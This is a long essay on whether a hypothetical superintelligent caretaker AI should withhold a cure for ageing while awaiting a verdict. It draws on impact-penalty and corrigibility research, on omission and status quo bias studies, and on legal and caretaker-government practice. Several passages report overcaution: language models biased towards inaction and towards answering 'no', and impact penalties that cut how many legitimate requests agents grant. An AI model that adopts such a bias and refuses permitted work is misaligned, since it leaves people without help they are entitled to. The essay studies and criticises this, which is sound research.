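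The comparison becomes harder as the wait goes on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses a similar question for a proposed AI that would only make predictions. Its users could ask what would happen if its answers had no influence on the world. But if that scenario contradicts the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and almost any answer could look valid. Ten years into the wait, a public caretaker's influence would be in nearly all of its data. The caretaker could instead simulate an alternative history from the first day, but nearly every child under ten would be a different person in that history, since small disturbances change who is conceived.

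Armstrong and Levinstein accept that, physically, "everything done or not done has an impact". They propose comparing the two futures only by a very large number of summary measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If an AI's choice of breakfast for one voter swings a close election, that should not count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. This deals with the children, who are different people but about as numerous. Someone still has to decide whether the death rate is one of the measurements, so the question of the cure remains unsettled.

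Greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because a superintelligence can foresee more of the differences its actions will make, while an AI that can't predict those effects will expect similar futures whether or not it acts. So Lindner and colleagues expect the penalty to push superintelligent agents towards doing nothing. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than single histories. This would help with weather and chance meetings, but no one had built a working version when they wrote.

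### Work since 2025

Recent researchers have kept the basic idea but use it differently. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) considers the same three baselines and picks the stepwise one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a penalty based on attainable utility above the task, so success at the task can never make up for a larger disturbance. If a caretaker's task were medical aid, the number of lives at stake would then make no difference, so the caretaker could not do the weighing that a stopping rule depends on.

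Other researchers work with language models, which act by writing text and commands. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant one team favours that might harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of requests they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Agents that received automatic reports of the errors they had caused seemed able to keep helping in safer ways.

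*RLVP* (2026) avoids the question of a baseline by penalising actions that a program can check. Its agent took destructive actions a sixth as often as one trained on results alone, and it issued more productive commands, so it wasn't just being passive. A caretaker could follow a similar list, with entries such as "don't destroy a laboratory's drug", but somebody would have to write it. The method's rules also favour penalties for actions over penalties for a lack of progress, so the list would stop a caretaker from blocking a cure much more easily than from withholding one.

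These newer systems also reflect a choice about what counts as harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows a language model an animal and the cost of not driving over it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. An instruction to avoid harm would not change that ranking unless the designers noticed it and disagreed with it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure how much an agent has changed the world, not how well things have gone. A caretaker could therefore score perfectly on such a measure while 62 million people died each year. The score would be correct, but it would not be a reason to think the policy is good.

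### Toy worlds as evidence

The early experiments are better evidence of failure than of success. In the 2020 experiments with exact calculations, each agent found the best possible policy for its reward, so taking the sushi was not a learning mistake. A more intelligent agent with the same reward would have the same reason to take it. The successes are harder to generalize, because an agent that passes five tests on a small grid may fail a sixth that nobody has thought of. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim a complete solution.

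The simulated worlds also leave out most of what makes a caretaker's position difficult. The hungry customer never objects, learns about the agent or changes his plans because of it. The agent has a simple "stay put" action, but it is unclear what that would mean for a machine that guards the whole planet. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing measures of impact require observing the state of the world, which restricts them to fairly simple settings.

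A caretaker might not work by subtracting a penalty from a reward. If it understood ordinary language, it would probably realise that "leave the world undisturbed" doesn't mean taking people's lunch away. But it would realise this because it had learned what people care about, not because it had a baseline. People disagree much more about ageing than about lunch, so it might still not know what to do for the woman of 84.

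## Experiments on the human and machine preference for inaction

People who hear about the withheld cure for ageing often feel that waiting is at least the more innocent choice. Psychologists have studied two tendencies that could produce this feeling. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge allowing harm more leniently than causing equal harm. *Status quo bias* is the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. If the feeling comes from either tendency, a caretaker's designers should trust it less. But people who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing think the leniency in omission bias is often correct, so they would dispute calling it a bias.

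### Harmful silence and harmful advice

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins in both endings. John also hopes for the same result in both, yet 37 students (65%) rated his silence less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it worse.

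Many of the students said that John's silence played a smaller part in causing the illness. A later experiment tested a more specific excuse, that the harm would have happened without the agent. In it, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. Either the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it, or his body is blocking the signal and he doesn't move. He does nothing in both cases, but 14 of 27 students thought blocking the signal was worse, because the message would have arrived if he had been somewhere else.

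A caretaker that does not intervene usually has the same excuse. That excuse would also clear Franz, the SS officer with a colleague ready to take his place, so some of the intuitive appeal of non-intervention may come from a principle that few philosophers would defend.

In an experiment on medical decisions, students considered whether to treat an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. The treatment would prevent that damage but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Students favoured doing nothing in 13% of comparisons, although it was more dangerous. When the researchers swapped the two numbers, students favoured treatment, now the more dangerous option, in only 2%. One student wrote that "there is something to be said for letting nature take its course".

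### Vaccines and the people they harm

*Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) describes a hypothetical flu that kills 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents the flu completely but has side effects that kill some children. Anyone who only wants fewer deaths should accept a vaccine that kills up to 9 in 10,000. Ritov and Baron asked 53 students how much risk the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Only 9% answered 9 or 10, and 23% would tolerate no risk. In another experiment, students deciding for a child of their own set an average limit of about 5.5 deaths per 10,000.

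The answers changed when the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the flu anyway. In that version, 47% of the students accepted a risk of 9. They objected mainly to killing children who would otherwise have lived.

That objection applies to people who might be hurt if others live longer, such as prisoners whose dictator would have died in year four without the cure. It doesn't apply to the woman of 84, since the cure is medically safe and she will die without it. A designer with a strong omission bias would give the prisoners a lot of weight and the people who die of old age very little.

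Ritov and Baron also studied the effect of missing information. They told students that some children belonged to a group susceptible to the vaccine, that no available test could identify them, and that the overall risk was the same as before. The average limit for a child of one's own fell from about 5.5 to 4.4. Telling students that they couldn't identify which children were susceptible to the flu made no significant difference.

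Designers could easily make the same mistake by listing the unknowns about a society without ageing and forgetting how much is also unknown about ten years under a machine that lets people die. A caretaker has a better reason to wait than the students did, because it may eventually get the missing information, but it should count the unknowns of waiting as well as those of acting.

### How strong is the effect?

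Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the reluctance to vaccinate found in the vaccination studies was about omissions, or was a bias at all. They argued, among other things, that people may struggle to balance numerical risks, so a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better test.

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) gave 313 Americans online the tennis story, which requires no arithmetic, and a second story about a witness to a car accident. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare silence with advice. People who read about a harmful act still judged it more harshly than others judged the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random reader of the harmful act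 would give a harsher rating than a random reader of the harmful omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The preregistered meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of the same size, 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. There was some evidence that studies without an effect had gone unpublished, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. The research is therefore evidence that people would blame a caretaker less for waiting than for acting, and weaker evidence that they would choose to wait in its place.

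Even the difference in blame may not extend to caretakers. Ritov and Baron note that people can show the opposite bias when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility, and the meta-analysis contains tentative evidence that a person's role matters. A superintelligent caretaker would have great responsibility, so intuitions about bystanders who keep quiet at dinner are a poor guide to how people would judge it.

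### Mistake or moral judgement?

Spranca and colleagues called the students' leniency a bias because they assumed, following Jonathan Bennett and the utilitarian Peter Singer, that the difference between acts and omissions doesn't matter morally when knowledge and intention are the same. Someone who accepts Quinn's or Woollard's defence of the distinction can say that many of the students were right. The experiments measure what people think, so they can't settle a dispute about what people should think. Calling the wish to withhold the cure "omission bias" assumes what a critic of waiting needs to prove.

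Spranca and colleagues conceded that people might make better judgements overall by consistently respecting the distinction between acts and omissions than by trying to reason ideally, but said they couldn't give a plausible reason why. A caretaker's unfinished goals may provide one, since a simple rule against large interventions could work better than its own calculations. Spranca and colleagues were more inclined to think that the distinction lets people feel righteous while ignoring suffering they could relieve with little sacrifice.

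Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, and people who want to release the cure have psychological habits too. A few students in the medical experiment justified treatment by saying it was better to do something than to wait for the epidemic. That would be a bad reason to release the cure if it were the only one.

Inconsistency is a more serious problem than leniency, because under any plausible moral theory, describing an option differently doesn't make it better. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. In one group, 72% of people chose the certain programme. Only 22% chose it in another group, to whom Tversky and Kahneman described it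 by saying that 400 people would die.

The word "saved" implies a baseline in which everyone will die without help, while "die" implies one in which everyone will live unless something goes wrong. The choice of baseline for a caretaker could have a similar effect. The cure saves the woman of 84 if the baseline is a world with no caretaker, but withholding it takes decades of life from her if the baseline is a world in which everyone has the cure. A designer whose opinion of the cure changes with the description doesn't yet have a considered opinion of it.

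### The pull of what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of choices, mostly about business and public policy. One question asked students to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and to choose between four investments. Some were told that the inheritance was in cash, and others that it was already invested in one of the four and could be moved at insignificant cost. When the money was in cash, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when it was already in those bonds and 21% when it was in another investment.

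Across all the choices, the results roughly fitted two equations:

share choosing an option that is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × (share choosing it in a neutral version)

share choosing an option when another is the status quo = 0.83 × (share choosing it in a neutral version).

An option that half the students would choose in a neutral version therefore gets about 59% when it is the status quo and 41% when another option is. Less popular options benefit more. With four options, one that would get 25% in a neutral version gets 38.5% as the status quo.

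The students weren't choosing with real money, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in health plans chosen by Harvard employees and in retirement investments made by university teachers. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a later replication with two online samples of just over 300 people each, found strong support for the bias in three of four scenarios, the exception being a choice of car colour.

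Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers that is even closer to the case of the cure. Researchers offered the same six combinations of price and reliability to two groups, one with reliable service and one with frequent interruptions. In the group with good service, 60.2% wanted to keep what they had, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with poor service, 58.3% wanted to keep what they had, and only 5.8% wanted the better service at its higher price. Some customers had probably adapted to their own service, but adaptation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Similarly, people who grew up with ageing and people who grew up without it might each regard their own condition as the sensible one.

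Keeping the status quo normally means doing nothing, so most of these studies can't distinguish a preference for the status quo from a preference for inaction. Ritov and Baron's *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992) separated the two with scenarios in which things change unless somebody acts, and found that people still preferred inaction.

A holding policy of non-intervention fits the preference for inaction, while freezing requires the caretaker to act whenever the world begins to change. If Ritov and Baron are right, the intuition that waiting is innocent offers little support for freezing. It offers even less for suppressing a cure that human scientists have found, because suppression requires action and changes what would otherwise have happened.

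### The Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord devised the four-step *Reversal Test* to detect status quo bias in a real moral argument. They were discussing a safe genetic method of raising human intelligence, which many people expected to have bad consequences.

1. Pick the quantity that a proposal would change, such as intelligence or lifespan.
2. Ask whether changing it in the proposed direction would have bad consequences overall.
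3. If so, ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also have bad consequences overall.
4. If both changes would be bad, ask for a reason to think that the present value is better than the values on either side.

The burden of proof moves because a quantity can take many values and very few of them are likely to be the best, so it would be a strange coincidence if the present value were among them. The test doesn't show that preferring the status quo is always wrong, since someone may have a good answer at step four.

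LessWrong's *Reversal test* uses lifespan as an example. Anyone who thinks longer lives would be bad should either want shorter ones or have a strong reason to think the present length is ideal. A caretaker that withholds the cure because longer lives would be dangerous before the verdict faces the same choice. It could make people age faster, so that the woman dies at 74, but nobody would accept that. Its designers therefore have to explain why the pace of ageing on the first day happens to suit a waiting period.

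They might answer that changing the pace in either direction would be disruptive. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), Bostrom and Ord added a second test because people tend to overestimate the downsides of a change and focus on short-term disruption rather than long-term benefits.

The *Double Reversal Test* starts with a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy, since it keeps intelligence where it is. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before the poisoning unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would put new poison in the water to prevent this. If the more intelligent society is acceptable in that case, it is hard to see why its consequences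 would be bad in a world that never had the poison.

In an equivalent story about ageing, a pollutant makes everyone age twice as fast, and the caretaker has an injection that permanently halves the speed of ageing. People with both age at the normal speed. Even a caretaker that wants to freeze the pattern of births and deaths would hand out the injection. In year three the pollutant breaks down, and everyone starts to age at half the normal speed. If slower ageing is too dangerous before the verdict, the caretaker should now release more pollutant.

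### Would anyone withdraw the cure?

Suppose ageing ended fifty years before the caretaker took power. The designers would be very unlikely to tell it to bring ageing back for ten years while it works out what people want. If a world without ageing is safe enough to keep during those ten years, the designers need a reason why it is too dangerous to create.

But the refusal to bring ageing back may have nothing to do with the status quo. Undoing a permanent repair would kill people. A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing can condemn that and still permit the caretaker to withhold a cure that nobody has. Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences and leave open whether there are constraints on action, so their test doesn't refute this defender.

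A fairer comparison would follow Ritov and Baron's method and make the caretaker passive in both cases. Suppose people stay young through monthly infusions from a factory that is about to fail, and only the caretaker can repair it. If the caretaker does nothing, ageing returns and it allows people to die, just as it does when it withholds a new cure. Someone who thinks it must repair the factory but may withhold the new cure can't rely on the difference between doing and allowing. The remaining difference is that one population already has its extra years.

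The change itself would be disruptive, which is a reason to wait. Pensions, careers and families depend on roughly the present lifespan, whereas a society that has lived without ageing for fifty years has already adjusted. But waiting avoids the disruption only if the verdict goes against the cure. If there is an 80% chance that the verdict will approve it, people will probably have to adjust anyway, and releasing the cure now adds only a 20% chance that they will adjust unnecessarily and then have to reverse the change.

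The reply that appeals to risk is stronger. Civilisation has survived for a long time, but only with ageing. A designer can therefore prefer the present lifespan because it is at least known to be tolerable, without believing that it is ideal. However, global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, and societies could mostly manage the problems this caused. That is fairly good evidence that they could manage a treatment that adds ten years, but much weaker evidence for one that adds a thousand, so a cautious caretaker could begin with the smaller change.

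G. A. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. Someone who agrees can admit that the replacement would be better and still want to keep the original, so they aren't making the mistake that Bostrom and Ord describe. But the woman of 84 is an existing valuable thing, and the cure preserves her. Cohen's view favours withholding the cure only if the thing worth preserving is the human life cycle, rather than the people now going through it.

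### Blaming robots that do nothing

People may judge a passive machine differently from a passive person. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a train with failed brakes that will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. They more strongly expected the robot than the man to switch the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for switching the train than for doing nothing.

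In a 2016 follow-up, Malle and other colleagues showed participants pictures of the robot. The difference in how participants judged the robot and the human appeared when the robot looked mechanical but not when it looked like a person. The public might therefore judge a caretaker differently depending on its appearance, which has no bearing on whether the woman should get the cure.

Still, designers who expect people to see waiting as innocent should take the first result seriously. Participants blamed the robot for inaction even though acting meant killing someone, and a caretaker that withholds a safe cure doesn't have that excuse. The experiments are evidence of how much trust a caretaker would lose by waiting, and that loss matters, but they don't establish that it would deserve the blame, since participants may have assumed that a robot's job is to follow calculations.

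### Language models that prefer to say no

A caretaker built from something like today's language models might have its own preference for inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models either to advise people facing realistic moral dilemmas or to answer as a human participant would. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers compared the models' answers on 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans.

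The models were more altruistic than the people when helping others required a personal sacrifice. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall result, they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the people did. Cheung and colleagues report that a second study with 490 participants confirmed this. It also found that, unlike the people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their decisions depended on the question's wording even when the physical action was the same.

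Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should the caretaker release the cure?" and "Should the caretaker withhold the cure?" Its answers would then depend more on the wording than on the cure. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, while the human participants showed neither. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

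The bias towards "no" would be especially dangerous in an extrapolation procedure. Some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants in psychology experiments, and a caretaker might likewise ask simulated people what they would want. If the simulations leaned towards "no", the caretaker could mistake this bias for a human wish that it leave the world alone. Designers could catch some of these errors by asking every question in both forms and rejecting preferences that change with the wording. A model that favours inaction under both wordings would pass this check, so designers would also need to compare its answers with those of real people.

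## How courts and caretaker governments act before a final decision

Judges and ministers sometimes have to act before anyone has settled who is right or who has a mandate. A lawsuit can take years, but a judge may have to decide in the first week whether the defendant can tear down the disputed house. Outgoing ministers have to run the country until voters or party leaders choose their successors. Both groups have worked out rules for the interval, and the designers of a superintelligent caretaker could learn from them.

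### Which status quo?

An *interim injunction*, which American lawyers call a preliminary injunction, is a court order that requires someone to do or stop doing something until the trial. The traditional view is that it preserves the status quo. A federal appeals court wrote in 1971 that the purpose of doing so is to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that the final judgment could not put right. According to the legal database Syfert, a Texas court was still quoting that sentence in 2024.

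Judges disagree about how seriously to take the phrase "preserve the status quo." Lannetti, a judge, explains that some treat it as a loose description of what interim orders are for, while others demand a stronger case from anyone who wants to change the status quo. In the stricter courts, a party gains an advantage if the judge accepts its account of what the status quo is.

Another ruling indexed by Syfert defines the status quo as "the last uncontested status which preceded the pending controversy". This definition avoids rewarding whoever acted fastest. If courts instead preserved the state of affairs on the day of the hearing, a company could break a contract on Monday and ask the court on Tuesday to preserve the new situation. To restore the last uncontested status, a court may have to change what is happening now.

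This definition treats two cases involving a cure for ageing differently. If human scientists find a cure and the caretaker stops them from selling it, the last uncontested state of affairs is their freedom to sell it, so the caretaker should let them. If the caretaker keeps its own cure secret, the last uncontested state of affairs is a world without a cure. The definition then favours non-intervention, but only because nobody could do anything about ageing before the caretaker arrived.

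A dispute about a canal in Florida shows that an instruction to keep things as they are can be ambiguous. By the time federal officials stopped work on the canal, its builders had created a reservoir, Lake Ocklawaha, that partly submerged a forest. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) recounts that the Forest Service recommended lowering the lake to save the trees, but supporters of the canal won an injunction that kept the water high and endangered the forest. A judge who wanted to keep things as they were would first have had to decide whether that meant preserving the water level or the living trees. Freezing is ambiguous in the same way, since a caretaker can preserve either the usual pattern of births and deaths or the particular people who are alive.

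The Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, later reversed the trial court's ruling on which side had the burden of persuasion, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Canal Auth. of Fla. v. Callaway* (1974). The appeals court also said there was no magic in the words "status quo", and that a judge should change the existing situation if it is itself causing irreparable injury.

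On that view, preserving the status quo is not a separate reason for a judge to act, because the aim of preventing irreparable harm already explains why a judge should leave a harmless status quo alone and alter a harmful one. The legal scholar Thomas Lee criticised the traditional doctrine in a 2001 article, and his criticism fits well with Sunstein's complaint that existing distributions aren't neutral just because they exist. A defender of the doctrine could answer that hurried judges make fewer mistakes if they presume against change. This is a reasonable argument for a presumption, but it depends on how often judges err and how much harm each kind of error does.

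### Leubsdorf's test and Posner's formula

A judge may refuse an interim injunction to a plaintiff who turns out to be right, or impose one on a defendant who turns out to be right. In 1978, the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that judges should compare these errors directly. As *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (Brooks 2023) summarises the idea, a court should grant an injunction when doing so minimises the expected irreparable harm that the law does not justify.

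Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this into a formula. The judge should grant the order if, and only if,

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

- P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, so it is also the probability that refusing the order would be a mistake.
- Hp is the irreparable harm that the plaintiff will suffer if the judge refuses the order.
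- 1 − P is the probability that the defendant will win, and so that granting the order would be a mistake.
- Hd is the irreparable harm that the defendant will suffer if the judge grants the order.

Harm to other people can be added to either side of the formula. Like the stopping rule for a caretaker's wait, the formula weights the damage from each kind of mistake by how likely that mistake is. Refusing the order gets no extra weight, even though refusing leaves things as they were.

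The case was about surgical staplers. Hospital Products, a small manufacturer in financial trouble, announced in June 1985 that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. American Hospital Supply sued, and in July a judge ordered Hospital Products to tell dealers that the distributorship was still in force. Posner thought the distributor faced a substantial loss because it held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock. The loss was irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent and probably couldn't pay damages later.

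The distributor had to post a $5 million bond to compensate Hospital Products if the order proved to be a mistake. Two months after the order, Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy. Posner upheld the order, though he acknowledged that money from the bond might arrive too late to save the company. The dissenting judge, Luther Swygert, thought the order might have helped destroy a business whose value no bond could measure. Granting or refusing an order that lasts only until trial can have permanent effects.

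### Applying the formula to the cure

Suppose a year remains before the verdict. The plaintiffs are the people who want the cure now, and the order they want is its release. There is a 30% chance that the verdict would approve release, so P is 0.3. If it would, withholding the cure for that year wrongly costs 60 million lives. Release is then the better choice if

0.3 × 60 million > 0.7 × Hd,

which is true as long as Hd, the irreparable harm of a wrongful release, is below about 26 million lives. Release can therefore be right even though the verdict will probably oppose it, because the harm from wrongly withholding the cure may be much greater than the harm from wrongly releasing it.

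The threshold is about 7 million if the chance of approval is 10%, and 60 million if it is 50%. The assumption that the cure would save 60 million lives is high, since that is nearly the number of people who die each year from all causes. If the cure would save 40 million, the threshold at a 30% chance of approval falls to about 17 million.

Because only irreparable harm counts, many of the objections to releasing the cure drop out. If longer lives bankrupt a pension fund or delay promotions, the caretaker can compensate the losers after the verdict, much as the distributor's bond was supposed to compensate Hospital Products. It can't compensate a woman of 84 who has died. Nor can it compensate people killed by a dictator who survives because of the cure, so their deaths do belong in Hd.

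### Objections to the formula

Posner said the formula was not a new legal standard and conceded that judges usually can't put numbers on its terms. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, nonetheless called Posner's attempts to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". In *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, a judge doubted that the formula would have improved a trial judge's careful opinion.

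Douglas Laycock, an expert on legal remedies, objects more specifically that the terms can't be single numbers even in theory, because each covers a range of possible developments with different probabilities (quoted in Bray 2026, *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*). He says judges should instead think in rough categories, such as a strong or weak case and severe or slight harm. A superintelligence could handle ranges better than a judge can, so this objection is weaker for a caretaker. But Hd might range from a few thousand deaths to billions, and its average would then depend heavily on the probability of the worst outcomes, which even a superintelligence might estimate badly.

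Brooks objects that the formula counts harm to the plaintiff only when the plaintiff deserves to win. A harm that the law permits is still a harm, as when someone kills in lawful self-defence. In the example, the formula counts all 60 million deaths if the verdict would approve release and none if it would not. That is hard to accept, because the 84-year-old woman loses as many years of life either way.

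If both kinds of harm count in full whatever the verdict, P no longer affects the decision, and the caretaker should release the cure whenever release would do less harm than 60 million deaths. Brooks thinks most judges would find the equivalent result unacceptable, because it would mean ignoring the law and deciding cases on their own view of costs and benefits. He concludes that judges shouldn't balance harms at the interim stage in any case where they couldn't do so after a full trial.

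His example is a 2022 Supreme Court decision on a rule that required workers at large companies to get vaccinated or take regular tests. The federal government said the rule would save over 6,500 lives. States and employers said it would cost billions of dollars and drive hundreds of thousands of people out of their jobs. The Court suspended the rule after finding it probably unlawful. It said, "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs," and that this responsibility belonged to elected politicians.

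The Court could decline to weigh the competing interests because, on its view, legislators had already done so when they wrote the statute. A caretaker can't avoid the weighing as easily, because during the waiting period the extrapolation procedure hasn't yet produced an equivalent of the statute. The caretaker could follow existing human laws in the meantime, but they were written for a world in which nobody could end ageing, and most of them don't address whether to release a cure.

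Brooks would have courts weigh the legal merits and option value instead of balancing harms. When two interim orders are equally likely to be right, a court should choose the one it can more easily reverse. This favours monthly infusions over withholding the cure, because people can stop the infusions after the verdict. With only a 30% chance of approval, though, the merits favour withholding, and under Brooks's test option value does not automatically outweigh them.

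### Keeping the court's options open

*The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (Bray, 2025) describes this kind of injunction as a way to hold things in place so that the parties can't undermine the remedies available to the court. For example, if a newspaper publishes a trade secret before trial, a later order to keep the secret is useless. Bray worries that federal judges increasingly use preliminary injunctions to announce an early decision on the merits instead.

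In a 2026 article, Bray argues that, if no precedent stood in the way, a judge should consider the irreparable harm from inaction, the irreparable harm from action, and how much the court is likely to learn about both. The merits matter because they affect the probability of each harm, but an early guess about the merits is unreliable. Bray would use them mainly to reject requests that don't raise a serious legal question. For the cure, the equivalent test would be whether a verdict in favor of release is plausible, even if it isn't probable.

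Judges can also learn from limited experiments. If a company challenges a new regulation, a judge can block it for that company, let it apply to others, and compare the results. Bray thinks this is most useful when a rule is new, since a court learns little from continuing to enforce an old one. Likewise, a caretaker would learn almost nothing about a society without ageing from another year of normal ageing, but it might learn a great deal by releasing the cure in several regions. People elsewhere would die for the sake of the comparison, however, so this argument supports a brief trial better than a long one.

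Bray also warns about *lock-in*, in which a judge who publicly predicts the outcome becomes reluctant to abandon that prediction. A caretaker that announced a provisional view of ageing might bias its own later work or encourage people to adapt their wishes to that view. It could reduce this risk by explaining a release as protection against irreparable harm, without predicting the verdict.

Bray recommends injunctions that expire on a fixed date, with agreed milestones for reviewing them. He also tells judges to look for an order that is good enough, because trying to prevent every possible harm before trial takes too much time and creates too many errors. A caretaker could follow that advice when deciding whether to intervene in small disputes, but it is a poor justification for tolerating 60 million deaths.

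### Governments without a mandate

A *caretaker government* is a human government that stays in office during an election or until its successor is ready. Australia has unusually detailed rules for this period, which begins when the Governor-General dissolves the lower house of parliament. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024) gives two reasons for restraint: the dissolved house can't hold ministers to account in the normal way, and the election may bring in a different government.

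Ministers therefore avoid decisions that would bind their successors. When such a decision can't wait, the guidance usually includes a less permanent option.

| Matter | Usual practice | If it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Major policy decision | Defer it | Consult the opposition before deciding |
| Important appointment | Defer it | Appoint someone temporarily |
| Large contract | Defer it | Let the next government cancel the contract |
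| International negotiation | Defer it or attend as an observer | Say that the next government must authorise the result |

Ordinary administration continues during the caretaker period. The government pauses nearly all its advertising campaigns at the start, but public health campaigns usually resume. Ministers have also given urgent financial help to areas in drought after consulting the opposition. In such cases, the minister should explain why the decision can't wait, allow time to discuss alternatives and consider the opposition's suggestions, but doesn't need its agreement.

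The conventions aren't based on the assumption that stopping everything would be neutral. A minister who closed the hospitals to avoid influencing the next government would be making a major policy decision. Continuing existing programmes isn't neutral in effect either, because it keeps the outgoing government's policies in force. Australians can tolerate this because the period is short and the next government can change those policies.

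A new caretaker AI can't just copy the instruction to carry on as before. That instruction keeps patients alive when a government already runs hospitals, but an AI that has just gained power and has never treated anyone would follow it by doing nothing. Australia's preference for temporary measures is more useful. For example, a caretaker could supply the cure as infusions and tell patients that the verdict may end the programme.

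Whether the cure counts as a major decision depends partly on who opposes it, because under the guidance, officials should consider whether a decision is contentious between the parties. Ending ageing would be contentious in a way that feeding a starving child is not, so on the Australian model the caretaker should consult defenders of a natural lifespan before acting. It could still go ahead if they disagreed, provided that the matter couldn't wait until the verdict, as is the case for a woman of 84 facing a ten-year wait.

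### Belgium's 541 days

Belgium tested this kind of restraint for much longer. After the election of 13 June 2010, Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties could not agree on a coalition or on how to reform the state. Yves Leterme's government, which had already resigned, stayed in office for 541 days, until Elio Di Rupo's government replaced it on 6 December 2011.

Belgian practice lets an outgoing government handle routine business, continue matters already under way and respond to emergencies. At first, the state paid its bills through monthly instalments based on the previous budget. Trains ran, officials paid pensions, and the regional governments kept their full powers. Belgium also held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2010, and had to carry out its duties with or without a full government.

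The outgoing ministers gradually did more. In early 2011, King Albert II asked them to prepare a full budget for the year, and parliament passed it. In March, with parliament's support, Belgium sent fighter jets to join the military intervention in Libya. In October, the government bought the Belgian arm of the failing bank Dexia for €4 billion. The Libya and Dexia decisions were not routine, but a later government could not have made either in time.

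Reforms of pensions and of the state itself had to wait for a political agreement. Waiting also did harm. In November 2011, with the euro crisis worsening, the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Belgium's debt, partly because of the political deadlock. The parties negotiating a new coalition agreed on a budget the next day.

Belgium's experience suggests that a government without a fresh mandate can manage if it has a working parliament, strong regions and permission to deal with emergencies. It is weaker evidence that a country can manage without a government, though it is sometimes cited as proof of that. Belgium's experience also suggests that a strict holding policy becomes harder to maintain as the wait gets longer. A government can do without a new budget for a few months, but after a year the lack of one is itself a serious problem.

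Judges and outgoing ministers therefore act in similar ways. They avoid commitments that would bind whoever decides later, and they act to prevent serious harm that nobody could undo later. When they have to act, they prefer measures that expire or that someone else can cancel. Guarding also avoids binding commitments, but it prevents only some irreversible harm, because it doesn't cover the deaths of individuals. First aid is closer to what courts and caretaker governments do, at least for hunger and infections. Whether it should include ageing is a harder question, because neither judges nor ministers have ever had to decide anything comparable.

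### Where the comparison breaks down

The restraint of these institutions does limited harm because it is usually brief. An Australian election campaign lasts several weeks. At the present rate, about 92 million people would die during a wait as long as Belgium's, and a superintelligence might have saved half of them. Rules that work well for deferring government contracts may therefore be very bad for a superintelligence that could cure diseases.

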